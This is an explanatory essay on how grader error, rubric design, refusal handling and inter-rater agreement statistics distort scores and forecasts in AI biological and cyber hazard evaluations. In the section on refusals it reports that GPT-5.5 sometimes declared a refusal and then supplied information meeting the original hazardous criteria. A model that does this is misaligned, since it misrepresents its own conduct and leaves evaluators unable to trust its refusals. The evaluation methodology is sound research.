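# Grader error in open-ended biological and cyber hazard evaluations, and its effect on capability forecasts

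## What is graded, by whom, and on what scale

A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, most often by giving practical help with a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a few non-profit groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, sets an indicative threshold for each test of wet-lab skill, usually the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored above three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as "High" capability in biology, the level that requires extra safeguards. Forecasters plot the same kind of score for successive models by release date and extend the line to estimate when models will reach some level that matters.

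Many of these tests now require an answer in the model's own words, such as a diagnosis of a failed experiment, a full laboratory plan, or a description of a weakness in a program. A person or another model then judges whether the answer is right, and is sometimes mistaken. If a grader misjudges two or three answers in a hundred, a score near 50 percent is barely affected, but near 0 or 100 percent the same errors can outweigh the difference between two generations of models.

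### From answer keys to open answers

ProtocolQA, a set of questions on laboratory troubleshooting, has multiple-choice and short-answer versions. The question writers took published protocols, introduced an error into each by changing or dropping a step, and described the bad result that would follow. The model has to find the fix. In the multiple-choice version, which the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes, the model picks from listed answers and a program compares its choice with a key. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model must write a short answer. Suppose the reference answer is that an incubation ran too cold, and the model replies that it ran too briefly. A longer incubation might also rescue the experiment, so the grader needs either bench experience or very good instructions to judge the answer.

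Grades for longer answers are less certain. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe how AISI tests whether a model can write a whole protocol. Their published example is a harmless task, writing instructions for modifying a petunia to survive a pesticide without the change spreading to other plants. They expect a good answer to exceed 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about ten times the length of an answer to a short question, and estimate that an expert would need several hours to write it. Such a plant can be made in many ways, so there can be no single reference answer. Instead, the grader checks the answer against a list of requirements and scores it from 0 to 10, where 5 or more means that the plan is feasible.

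Cyber tasks seem easier to grade because a computer can often check the result, but some still require judgement. In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluators hide a short piece of text inside a target system, and a model that produces the text has evidently got in. On ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks that OpenAI ran on Astra, a model succeeds only if it retrieves the hidden text and a second model confirms that it used the intended weakness and not a shortcut. When the task is to explain a weakness in words, there is no hidden text to check for, so a grader has to judge the explanation.

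One reason to give up an answer key, despite its convenience, is that models can guess. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing scores 25 percent by guessing, so the bottom quarter of the scale is useless. Evaluators can make guessing harder and still keep the key. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, writes virology questions with four to ten statements, and the model must mark all the true ones and no others. A blind guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. But the model is still choosing among statements an expert wrote, and a real user with a failed experiment has no such list.

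Saturation was a stronger reason for evaluators to move away from multiple-choice tests. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that on most publicly described multiple-choice biology benchmarks, models had gone from scoring below human experts in early 2023 to scoring well above them, close to full marks. When every new model scores in the high nineties, a test can barely rank them. Ho and Berg also doubted that planted errors resemble those in real laboratories, and making the questions open-ended does not address that concern.

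Open-ended questions are also more realistic. A useful assistant has to plan and explain, while short questions with one right answer mostly measure what it knows. According to *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the original benchmark, which is the source of ProtocolQA, used multiple choice to make grading easier. The new version relies mostly on open responses, uses longer protocols, and often requires the model to find documents itself. The paper reports accuracy drops of 26 to 46 percent. Both the format and the harder material contributed, but they changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. AISI's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* notes that open questions give a much fuller picture of a model but are harder to write and grade.

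Open-ended tests can also saturate. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from 156 short-answer questions on protocols that are not available online, and it now suspects that the test is approaching saturation, with Astra scoring 48 percent. That is a low score for a test near saturation. Refusals account for 15 of the missing 52 points, and flawed questions and misgraded answers may well explain some of the rest.

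### The scoring chain

An answer becomes a point on a forecaster's chart, and then a date, in stages:

answer → rubric → grader → verdict → pass rate → logit → trend line → forecast

*FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science questions, gives each of its research questions a rubric, which is a written list of scoring criteria with points that add up to ten. The grader awards points for the criteria an answer meets. Under the pass rule, an answer needs at least seven points to pass, and the pass rate is the share of answers that do.

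A grader can be an expert, a non-expert, a program or a language model. *FrontierScience* uses GPT-5 to avoid paying experts to read every answer. Names for model graders include "autograder" and "LLM judge". RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* uses "autograder" only for a model that scores one answer at a time, as a pass rate requires, and not for one that chooses the better of two. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a model grader on step-by-step laboratory instructions and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study before anyone could be sure it worked.

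The pass rule can substantially change the reported result. On *LifeSciBench*, a benchmark of professional life-science tasks, the best model earned a normalised rubric score of 0.576 but passed 36.1 percent of the time. Only the pass rate is a share of successes, and forecasters convert it into a logit, plot it against release date and extend the trend.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, charts scores on open troubleshooting questions against expert baselines of 44 percent in biology and 38 percent in chemistry. A set of model graders marks the answers. In cyber, the report finds that the length of task a model can complete doubles roughly every eight months. AISI warns that the report "should not be read as a forecast", but people extrapolate from such trends anyway, and any grading errors carry over into their forecasts.

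### Two pass rates and two ways to be wrong

The true pass rate, θ, is the share of answers that are correct. The observed pass rate, p, is the share that the grader marks correct. The two can differ because graders make two kinds of error. The false-fail rate, a, is the share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong, and the false-pass rate, b, is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks correct. (Medical statisticians would call 1 − a the grader's sensitivity and 1 − b its specificity.) These definitions assume that whether an answer is correct is a matter of fact. A protocol, for example, is correct if the experiment works, but few evaluators can afford to run the experiment, so in practice they rely on the verdict of trusted experts.

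Suppose a grader with a = 5 percent and b = 10 percent marks 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. On average it fails 4 of the 80 correct answers and passes 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so the observed score is 78. Six verdicts are wrong, but the score is off by only two because the two kinds of error partly cancel. They can't cancel at the ends of the scale, where only one kind is possible. If all 100 answers are correct, the same grader gives an average score of 95.

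It also matters whether an error recurs when the same answer is graded again. Sometimes a grader gives the same answer two different verdicts. Repeated grading removes most of this variation, which is why AISI has its model grader score each long-form answer ten times and takes the median.

Grading an answer repeatedly does not correct an error that comes from the item itself. Pencharz and colleagues point out that if an answer uses a valid method missing from the rubric, the grader will mark it down however many times it reads the answer. The petunia task had a recurring error toward leniency. The rubric required the answer to name the particular DNA vector that carries the new gene into the plant. The human experts enforced this requirement, but the model grader tended to accept a generic vector, so the same lenient score could recur across answers.

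An error can also affect a model's results as a whole. OpenAI's biology results contain a large shift of this kind, caused by a scoring convention rather than by graders misreading answers. On a 60-question multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90 percent. The difference amounts to 16 questions, and the 80 percent threshold falls between the two scores. OpenAI adds that Astra refuses notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes very large jumps in reported scores mostly to safety training. A forecaster who took those scores at face value would mistake more frequent refusals for greater skill. Adding questions to the test would not correct this error, since the shift applies to all of them.

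### Why forecasters stretch the scale

Pass rates are an awkward scale for measuring progress because they stop at 100 percent. A model that goes from 50 to 60 percent has solved a fifth of the questions it used to fail, while one that goes from 89 to 99 percent has solved ten-elevenths of them, yet the two gains look identical on a plain chart. A straight line fitted to rising pass rates will also eventually predict scores above 100 percent.

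The logit removes the ends:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, so 50 percent becomes 0 and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The usual justification for using it comes from test theory. In the model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the logit of a person's chance of answering an item correctly is that person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Equal steps in ability are then equal steps in logits, but they add fewer and fewer percentage points as the pass rate nears 100 percent. An AI model that starts at 50 percent and gains one logit at a time goes to 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99.3 percent, so the first step adds 23 points and the fifth adds about one. On a test whose items differ in difficulty, equal steps in ability match equal steps in the logit of the overall score only approximately, but the percentage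 gains still shrink near the top.

The logit magnifies small score changes near the top of the scale, whether they come from real gains or from grading mistakes. Suppose one verdict on a 100-item test changes from fail to pass.

| Items marked correct | Logit before | Logit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 51 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80 to 81 | 1.39 | 1.45 | 0.06 |
| 90 to 91 | 2.20 | 2.31 | 0.12 |
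| 95 to 96 | 2.94 | 3.18 | 0.23 |
| 98 to 99 | 3.89 | 4.60 | 0.70 |

Marking one more answer correct raises the logit more than seventeen times as much at 98 out of 100 as at 50. The effect is symmetric at the bottom of the scale, where a drop from 2 correct to 1 lowers the logit by 0.70. At 100 out of 100 the logit has no finite value, so the analyst has to adjust the formula, commonly by adding half an item to both the passes and the failures.

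One verdict moves the logit by 0.70 on the shorter test because, near the top of the scale, the logit depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Going from two failures to one adds about ln 2, or 0.69, however long the test is. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2 percent of the 262 reverse-engineering challenges in SRE-Bench, leaving two unsolved. If one of those two verdicts were wrong, the logit would also move by 0.70. Astra's reported scores on OpenAI's open-answer biology tests, 41 and 48 percent, are near the middle of the scale, where one verdict hardly changes the logit.

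Scores near the top of the scale are noisy even without grader error. At 98 correct out of 100, the sampling error of the logit is about 0.71, so a single misgraded answer has no more effect than the chance selection of questions. But sampling error shrinks as the test grows, falling to 0.07 with 10,000 questions at the same pass rate. A grader who wrongly fails one answer in every hundred still turns a score of 99% into 98%, which lowers the model's result by 0.70 logits.

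## Rubrics and pass rules

A grader compares an answer with a rubric, so a mistake in the rubric becomes a mistake in the score even if the grader applies the rubric perfectly. Developers keep most hazard rubrics secret because a list of what a good answer contains would nearly give away the answer. But two benchmarks of ordinary laboratory work, LifeSciBench and BenchBench-Protocol, use similar rubrics, and their developers have published the details.

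### Who writes the criteria and how much they count

For *LifeSciBench*, 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks and 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. All of them had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Under their guidelines, a criterion should test a single claim, rest on evidence or expert consensus, and be answerable yes or no from the response alone. Other experts then reviewed each task in at least two rounds. They checked that the question asked for everything the rubric rewarded, and they required either a verifiable answer or the agreement of at least 90 percent of domain experts. Another 453 scientists later rated the tasks, and 96.5 percent of them agreed that the tasks had a sound scientific basis. Because they rated whole tasks, it is unclear how many of the criteria are wrong.

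Each criterion carries points, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70 percent of the total. The weights are judgement calls, and some have odd consequences. One published task describes an experiment on mice that carry human brain immune cells, and asks whether the results are enough to support an antibody against Alzheimer's disease. The correct answer is no, but saying so earns only 5 of the 72 points. The rest are for naming particular weaknesses of the experiment, so an answer could in principle name them all, reach the wrong conclusion and still pass with 93 percent. Rubric writers can prevent this by also listing disqualifying statements. Each rubric in SecureBio's World Class Bio, a test of rare expert knowledge, lists both what an answer must contain and what it must not.

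In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took their criteria from real laboratory work. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling, a laboratory software platform, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task, and the team kept only tasks that got one of the top two ratings for rubric accuracy and several other qualities. The grader gives each criterion 0, 1 (partial credit) or 2 points and multiplies the points by the criterion's weight. A model's score is the share of the available credit it earns, averaged over ten attempts at each task. There is no pass rule, so the 59.2 percent scored by the best model, Claude Opus 5, is its average credit, not the share of tasks it solved.

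Criteria taken from real work can reward choices that had no scientific basis. A scientist may have swapped a reagent because the new one worked better or because it was already in the freezer, and only the first reason belongs in a rubric. Singhal writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that the team had to learn to tell idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning.

### Errors in the rubric itself

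Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Reviewers catch some of these mistakes, but the usual way to make a benchmark hard is to remove questions that models answer well, and this raises the share of questions with mistakes the reviewers missed. *FrontierScience* tested its draft research questions on OpenAI's models and discarded or heavily revised any on which a model scored well. A question with a wrong reference answer tends to survive this filter, because a model that answers it correctly scores badly. Suppose that 2 of 100 draft questions have wrong reference answers, and that models can solve 80 percent of the other 98. Discarding the solved questions leaves about 20 sound ones and both flawed ones, so the flawed share rises from 2 percent to 9 percent. *FrontierScience* also had at least two independent experts review each research question, which should remove some of the flawed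 ones.

A second kind of error, which Pencharz and colleagues point out, occurs when a valid answer is missing from the rubric. In the simplest case, the missing answer is another name for the same thing. The gene CD274 is also called PD-L1 and B7-H1, and a program that checks for one exact string would mark the other two wrong. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis in biology, avoids this by looking names up in reference databases.

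No database lists every valid method. In a LifeSciBench task on flaws in a DNA methylation study, 10 of the 68 points are for recommending one particular quality-control method, so an answer that solved the problem another way would lose those points.

Troubleshooting questions are especially prone to this error because several faults can produce the same bad result. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists built TroubleshootingBench by planting errors in 52 protocols they had used themselves, much as in ProtocolQA, and writing three questions on each. Test-takers have to infer which error caused the failure. When 12 other experts took the test, their 80th-percentile score was 36.4 percent. The score may be low because the questions are very hard or because the reference answers exclude some reasonable diagnoses, and we can't tell which from the score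 alone. If the reference answers are too narrow, they lower both the expert threshold and the models' scores, so the error partly cancels when models are compared with experts, but not in a trend line through the models' scores.

If a rubric includes a vague criterion such as "adequate controls", each grader has to decide what is adequate, and even experts may disagree. BenchBench-Protocol uses only three levels of credit partly to make its model grader more consistent, though this loses finer distinctions between answers.

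Rubrics can also require a step that an expert would leave out because it is routine or because nobody asked for it. This happened by accident in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across eight sets of tasks. But in the last part of a long virology task, the prompt for human participants lacked an instruction that 3 of the 10 criteria depended on, so a person could have answered the question perfectly and scored 7 out of 10. The researchers graded the human answers on the other seven criteria but did not regrade the models' answers, which still had to meet all ten, so the two sets of scores for that part are not strictly comparable.

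### How small errors compound

How far such errors distort the final score depends on the pass rule. Suppose an answer must meet all n criteria, and the grader wrongly fails any one of them with probability e. If the errors are independent, a perfect answer passes with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Criteria | e = 1% | e = 2% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
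| 25 | 78% | 60% | 28% |

With 25 criteria, the average for LifeSciBench, a 1 percent error rate on each criterion would produce a false-fail rate (a) of 22 percent for the whole answer if errors were independent. The true rate would probably be somewhat lower because errors tend to cluster. A grader who misreads a terse answer may wrongly fail several criteria at once, so the same number of errors falls on fewer answers. If the errors always coincided, the false-fail rate would be 1 percent.

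Requiring an answer to meet every criterion keeps out bad answers. If the grader has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly crediting each missed criterion, an answer that misses three will pass about once in a million times. Some benchmarks apply this rule to numerical results, which a program can check. On *scBench* (2026), which tests the analysis of data from single cells, a program compares each number with its target, and the answer fails if any number is outside the tolerance.

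LifeSciBench's 70 percent threshold almost eliminates the risk that grader error will fail a perfect answer. If 25 criteria have equal weight, an answer needs 18 to pass, so the grader would have to wrongly reject eight to fail a perfect one. Answers near the threshold are more at risk. If an answer meets exactly 18 criteria, a single wrong rejection fails it unless the grader also credits a criterion it doesn't meet. If the grader has a 1 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion the answer meets, it will make at least one such error about one time in six.

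When a rubric weights its criteria unequally, an answer can fail by missing only a few heavily weighted ones. In the rubric for the DNA methylation task, 2 of the 11 criteria carry 22 of the 68 points, and an answer that misses only those two gets 68 percent and fails. One criterion gives 10 points for the recommended method, and the other gives 12 for checking a particular column in a data file. A response that handled both problems soundly in some other way would fail even if the grader made no errors.

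Averaging partial credit keeps grader errors from compounding. If the grader wrongly rejects 1 percent of criteria, a perfect answer scores 99 percent on average whether the rubric has 10 criteria or 25. But averaging also gives credit for work that may be useless until it is complete. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), a later Benchling test on planning DNA constructs, describes a task that called for five constructs. Of the 39 designs that models submitted, 38 had four constructs right, but none included the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation. With equal credit for each construct, those 38 designs would score 80 percent, although the experiment could not have settled the question.

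BenchBench-Cloning has a much stricter pass rule for such tasks. A program first scores the DNA sequences and the construction steps. On 10 of the 15 design tasks, a model grader also scores the written reasoning against a rubric, and the final score is the product of the two. An answer needs at least 0.9 to pass, so a small error in either part can fail a good answer. For example, scores of 0.94 on both parts multiply to 0.88.

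The choice between average credit and pass rate also affects how fast models seem to improve. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for the life sciences, average LifeSciBench credit rose from 51.9 to 57.6 percent, a gain of 0.23 logits. The pass rate rose from 25.7 to 36.1 percent, a gain of 0.49 logits, so a forecaster using it would see about twice as much progress in the same answers. Both figures are correct, but a trend line that mixed the two measures would be wrong.

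Averaging also doesn't correct for a consistently lenient grader. Sivakumar and colleagues had two models grade the same answers to 20 BenchBench-Protocol tasks. The graders gave identical scores 81.2 percent of the time and almost never differed by more than one level. But Claude Opus 5 was more lenient, giving an average score of 47.1 percent, compared with 41.4 percent from GPT-5.6 Terra, the benchmark's regular grader. The paper describes the differences as not significant, which is hard to reconcile with its 95 percent confidence interval of 3.8 to 7.8 points for the gap. On the full benchmark, a gap of about the same size separates the second-best model from the fifth.

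### Checking against known targets

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark of 129 computational biology problems that needs no rubrics. OpenAI simulates the data for each problem, so it knows the correct result. The model estimates one or more quantities from a messy dataset, and a program compares its estimates with the known values. According to *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), an answer passes only if every quantity falls within a tolerance set for that problem.

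OpenAI objects to rubrics because scores vary with the model grader and the length of the answer. It also wanted to avoid a common fault of benchmarks built on historical data, where two analysts can choose different but equally defensible cutoffs and only the one who agrees with the benchmark's author gets the point. With simulated data, OpenAI could adjust each problem until reasonable choices led to accepted results and plausible but mistaken analyses did not. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems. When OpenAI published the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and few of those passes are likely to be grading mistakes.

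The method provides this confidence only when a question has a numerical answer and involves a process that someone can simulate. Most questions in biological hazard tests have neither. Nobody can yet simulate a failed cell culture well enough to check a written diagnosis, for example. Simulated data also contain only the irregularities that their creators thought to include. Even with simulated data, different phrasing of the question can greatly change which analyses seem permissible, as one of the outside reviewers observed.

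Grading only final results also leaves partial progress out of the score. *scBench-Long* (2026), which grades long analyses of single-cell data this way, acknowledges that a model can solve many of the subproblems and still fail, and that a fixed target penalises some valid claims its developers did not anticipate. A model grader uses rubrics to diagnose where an analysis went wrong, but the rubric results do not count toward the benchmark score.

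BenchBench-Cloning grades 50 of its 65 tasks with a simulator that executes the model's protocol step by step and accepts any route that ends in the right DNA molecule. This handles valid approaches that the task writers didn't foresee better than a written rubric could. Such a simulator is possible because the rules for cutting and joining DNA are regular enough to program. However, its limits are a new source of error, because a protocol that breaks one of them fails even if it would work in the lab.

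### Refusals

Evaluators also need a rule for questions the model refuses to answer, which can be a large share of a hazard test. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and scores s on the rest, evaluators commonly calculate its result in one of three ways.

| Treatment of refusals | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | (1 − r) × s | Help that the model gives when asked |
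| Leave out | s | Skill on the questions it answers |
| Count as correct | r + (1 − r) × s | Upper limit on its skill |

OpenAI used the last of these rules for its cautious upper bound for Astra on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as 0 on their long virology task. They ran four models ten times on each part, and two of the models refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the average for models working alone. Novices with AI models beat that average on only two test sets, including this one. Part of the gap here consists of refusals, so it doesn't show that the novices added expertise the models lacked.

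In its April 2026 tests of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, SecureBio corrected scores for refusals by excluding the refused questions. This correction can change which model scores higher. On World Class Bio, the older GPT-5.4 refused about 16 percent of the questions and scored 57.2 percent after correction, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9 percent and scored 53.2 percent. If refusals counted as 0, GPT-5.4 would score about 48 percent and GPT-5.5 about 51 percent. SecureBio publishes scores with and without the correction for one set of computer-based biology tasks.

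Leaving refusals out of the score works badly when there are many of them, because models don't refuse at random. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of a SecureBio test on dangerous pathogens and outscored GPT-5.5 on the remainder, which is less than a tenth of the test and probably contains the least sensitive questions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Claude Opus 4 would do on the questions it refused. SecureBio puts a warning sign next to such results on its charts.

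Some refusals also contain an answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 would sometimes decline a task, offer a safer alternative, and then provide information that met the original criteria. On one planning task, the model made a refusal statement in every run and still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score excludes every run with such a statement, even if the model then did part of the work, so it can miss real capability. A fixed score of 0 would miss it too, so the grader has to score what follows the refusal.

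BenchBench-Protocol gives 0 to answers in the wrong format, as it does to refusals. GLM 5.2, an open model, came eighth of nine with 36.9 percent, and 12.1 percent of its attempts were malformed. If malformed answers and refusals were left out for every model, it would have scored about 42 percent and come fifth, assuming these were no more common on hard tasks than on easy ones. The lower figure may be more useful to someone who needs a working answer every time, but forecasts of models' biological knowledge should use the higher one, because developers can fix formatting much faster than they can add that knowledge.

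The treatment of refusals matters most near the top of the scale. If refusals count as 0, a model that scores 95 percent on the questions it answers but refuses 5 percent of all questions drops to about 90 percent, a loss of 0.72 logits. For a model that scores 50 percent on the questions it answers, the same refusal rate lowers the score by only 0.10 logits. If developers train each new model to refuse more often, scores that count refusals as 0 can level off or fall while the underlying skill rises.

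## How far human experts agree

Evaluators ask an expert to check whether a grader has applied a rubric correctly. Experts make mistakes too, and evaluators estimate their error rate from how often the experts disagree with each other.

Comparing experts' grades can reveal mistakes that only some of them make, but it misses any mistake they share. Some common agreement statistics can also be misleading when nearly all the answers are correct, as on a test that models have almost saturated.

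### Running an agreement study

Evaluators have two or more graders score the same answers without seeing each other's marks. An expert who knows that a colleague gave an answer 7 out of 10 will tend to give a score close to 7, so their agreement partly reflects deference. For the same reason, evaluators should calculate agreement from the scores graders gave before any discussion.

Graders should not know who or what wrote each answer, since an expert who expects the newest model to do well may read its answers more generously. Shuffling the answers helps because a mediocre plan looks better after a terrible one. Many studies begin with a short training session. For example, non-experts who marked school essays for RAND first scored eight practice items and then saw the accepted scores.

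The evaluators also need a way to settle disagreements. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used a typical procedure to grade AI developers' safety reports against a checklist. For most of the evaluations in those reports, two analysts worked independently and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the disagreements and settled the few that remained by majority vote.

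### What the statistics measure

Percent agreement is the share of answers that two graders mark the same way. Suppose two experts each mark 100 answers. Both pass 80 of them, both fail 10, and they split on the other 10, with each expert passing five that the other fails. They agree on 90 percent. But each expert passes 85 percent of the answers, so they would agree on 74.5 percent on average even if they assigned those passes at random.

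Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far two graders exceed chance agreement, as a share of the most they could exceed it by:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two experts have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For scales with several levels, analysts often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

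Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of graders, for ordered scales and for studies in which some scores are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) explains that Krippendorff suggested relying only on values above 0.8 and drawing tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. In that study, two groups of four graders, mostly third-year students, had an average alpha slightly below 0.

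Alpha can be unstable when there are few graders. If one of three experts dissents, two of the three pairs disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers on microbes and cancer, and their alpha was 0.34. The researchers concluded that the experts agreed poorly, but also found that a single different response could change alpha a great deal.

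For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. Three people who marked Linux exams for *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) had an ICC of 0.949, so about 95 percent of the variation came from differences in the students' work.

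An ordinary correlation is less demanding because it ignores consistent differences in strictness. Suppose one grader gives four answers 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and another gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.45. If the pass mark is 5, the first grader reports a pass rate of 100 percent and the second reports 50 percent. A difference in strictness can push Krippendorff's alpha below 0, as in a worked example in *Skewed Score* (2025), where human graders score consistently higher than model graders but the graders differ little in how they treat particular items.

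Graders don't always agree with themselves, either. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) describes an experienced grader who marked the same answers twice, seven years apart, using the same rubric. The weighted kappa between his two sets of scores was 0.88, which is a rough guide to the best agreement two different people could reach on those tasks.

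### From agreement to error

None of these statistics is an error rate, but percent agreement implies one under some strong assumptions. Suppose two graders mark answers pass or fail, each is wrong with probability e whether the answer is correct or not, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e gives:

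e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

| Agreement | Implied error of each grader |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11.3% |
| 90% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 98% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

When two graders disagree about a pass or fail, exactly one of them is wrong, so each grader's implied error rate is slightly more than half the disagreement rate. Agreement of 90 percent implies that each expert misjudges about one answer in nineteen. For an error rate of 1 percent, experts would have to agree 98 percent of the time.

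The agreement rate between two experts also doesn't show which of them is more accurate. The 90 percent figure fits two experts who are each wrong 5.3 percent of the time, or one who is never wrong and another who is wrong 10 percent of the time. An evaluator who uses only one of them to grade the full test doesn't know which error rate applies.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Experts who studied the same textbooks have some of the same gaps, and they may both miss the flaw in a plausible protocol. Suppose two experts each misgrade 5 percent of answers. This includes 2 percent of all answers on which they make the same mistake because of something they learned in training, and their other mistakes are independent. They will agree on 94.2 percent of answers, from which the formula gives an error rate of 3.0 percent. This estimate leaves out the shared mistakes because they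 count as agreement.

A shared rubric can have the same effect. In AISI's petunia task, the experts enforced the rubric's requirement to name a particular DNA vector, but Pencharz and colleagues question whether naming it makes the plan much more likely to work. If it doesn't, two experts who fail an answer for omitting the vector will agree with each other, but both grades will be wrong.

The benefits of training graders are hard to judge from agreement alone. Training can make graders more accurate by preventing careless errors and clarifying vague criteria, but it can also teach them all the trainer's mistakes. Agreement rises in both cases, so evaluators need experts who took no part in the training or in writing the rubric to regrade some answers.

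Shared mistakes may become more common as models improve. Zhang and colleagues argue that even human experts are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably. If no grader recognizes that a model's answer is correct, all of them may mark it wrong, and an agreement study would record a unanimous verdict.

### Kappa near the top of the scale

Kappa depends on the share of correct answers in the set as well as on the graders. The table shows how kappa changes with that share for two independent graders who each wrongly fail 3 percent of correct answers and wrongly pass 2 percent of incorrect ones.

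| Correct answers in the set | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.1% | 50.0% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 94.4% | 78.1% | 0.74 |
| 95% | 94.3% | 85.7% | 0.60 |
| 98% | 94.2% | 90.7% | 0.38 |
| 99% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 0.24 |

The graders are equally careful in every row and their agreement barely changes, but kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.24. When nearly everything passes, two graders would agree most of the time by chance, which leaves little room to do better than chance. An evaluator who saw only a kappa of 0.38 might retrain two good graders or throw out a good rubric.

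When nearly all the answers in a set are correct, a low kappa means that a fail verdict is unreliable in that set, even though each grader rarely makes mistakes. If 98 of 100 answers are correct, each grader fails about 4.9 answers on average, and about 2.9 of those are correct. When one grader fails an answer, the other also fails it only 41 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent in a set where half the answers are correct.

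The ICC has a similar problem when the answers are all about equally good. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the work of AI agents on a biomedical task, and the ICC for a single rating was −0.15. The experts differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of agent being compared. In a small sample, the ICC can be negative when the outputs differ little compared with how much the raters disagree.

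Percent agreement can mislead in the opposite direction. If 98 percent of answers are correct, someone who passes every answer without reading it will agree with a careful grader 95.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than a second careful grader would. This shows up in kappa, which is 0 for anyone who gives every answer the same mark.

Some researchers use a version called prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its measures. For pass-or-fail marks, it equals twice the proportion of answers on which the graders agree, minus 1. The two careful graders get 0.90 when half the answers are correct and 0.88 when 98 percent are, so this version solves the problem in the table. But it only rescales percent agreement, and the person who reads nothing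 also gets 0.90.

Publishing the counts behind an agreement statistic is more useful than publishing the statistic alone. These counts are how many answers both graders passed, how many both failed and how many they split on. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how instructors assess academic writing, goes partway by reporting the score distribution for criteria that nearly everyone meets or nearly everyone misses.

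Agreement on a nearly saturated test is also a poor measure of how often graders pass wrong answers, because there are so few wrong answers. If both graders in the example wrongly passed 50 percent of incorrect answers instead of 2 percent, their agreement on the set with 98 percent correct would fall only from 94.2 to 93.3 percent. Evaluators can measure this error only by including many more wrong answers than the latest model would produce.

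### What hazard evaluators have published

In the 2025 study by Persaud and colleagues, three biologists with doctorates scored 48 question-and-answer pairs on biological techniques. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had written the answers. Each question had its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. RAND, which later reused the data for its work on autograders, reports that the biologists received no training and saw the pairs in a fixed order. RAND averaged the three grades and treated the average as the correct grade.

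The published summary of the 2025 study doesn't report how closely the biologists agreed with each other, and RAND's later results use only the average. The summary's preliminary finding that a model grader reached "parity with human experts" means little without this information.

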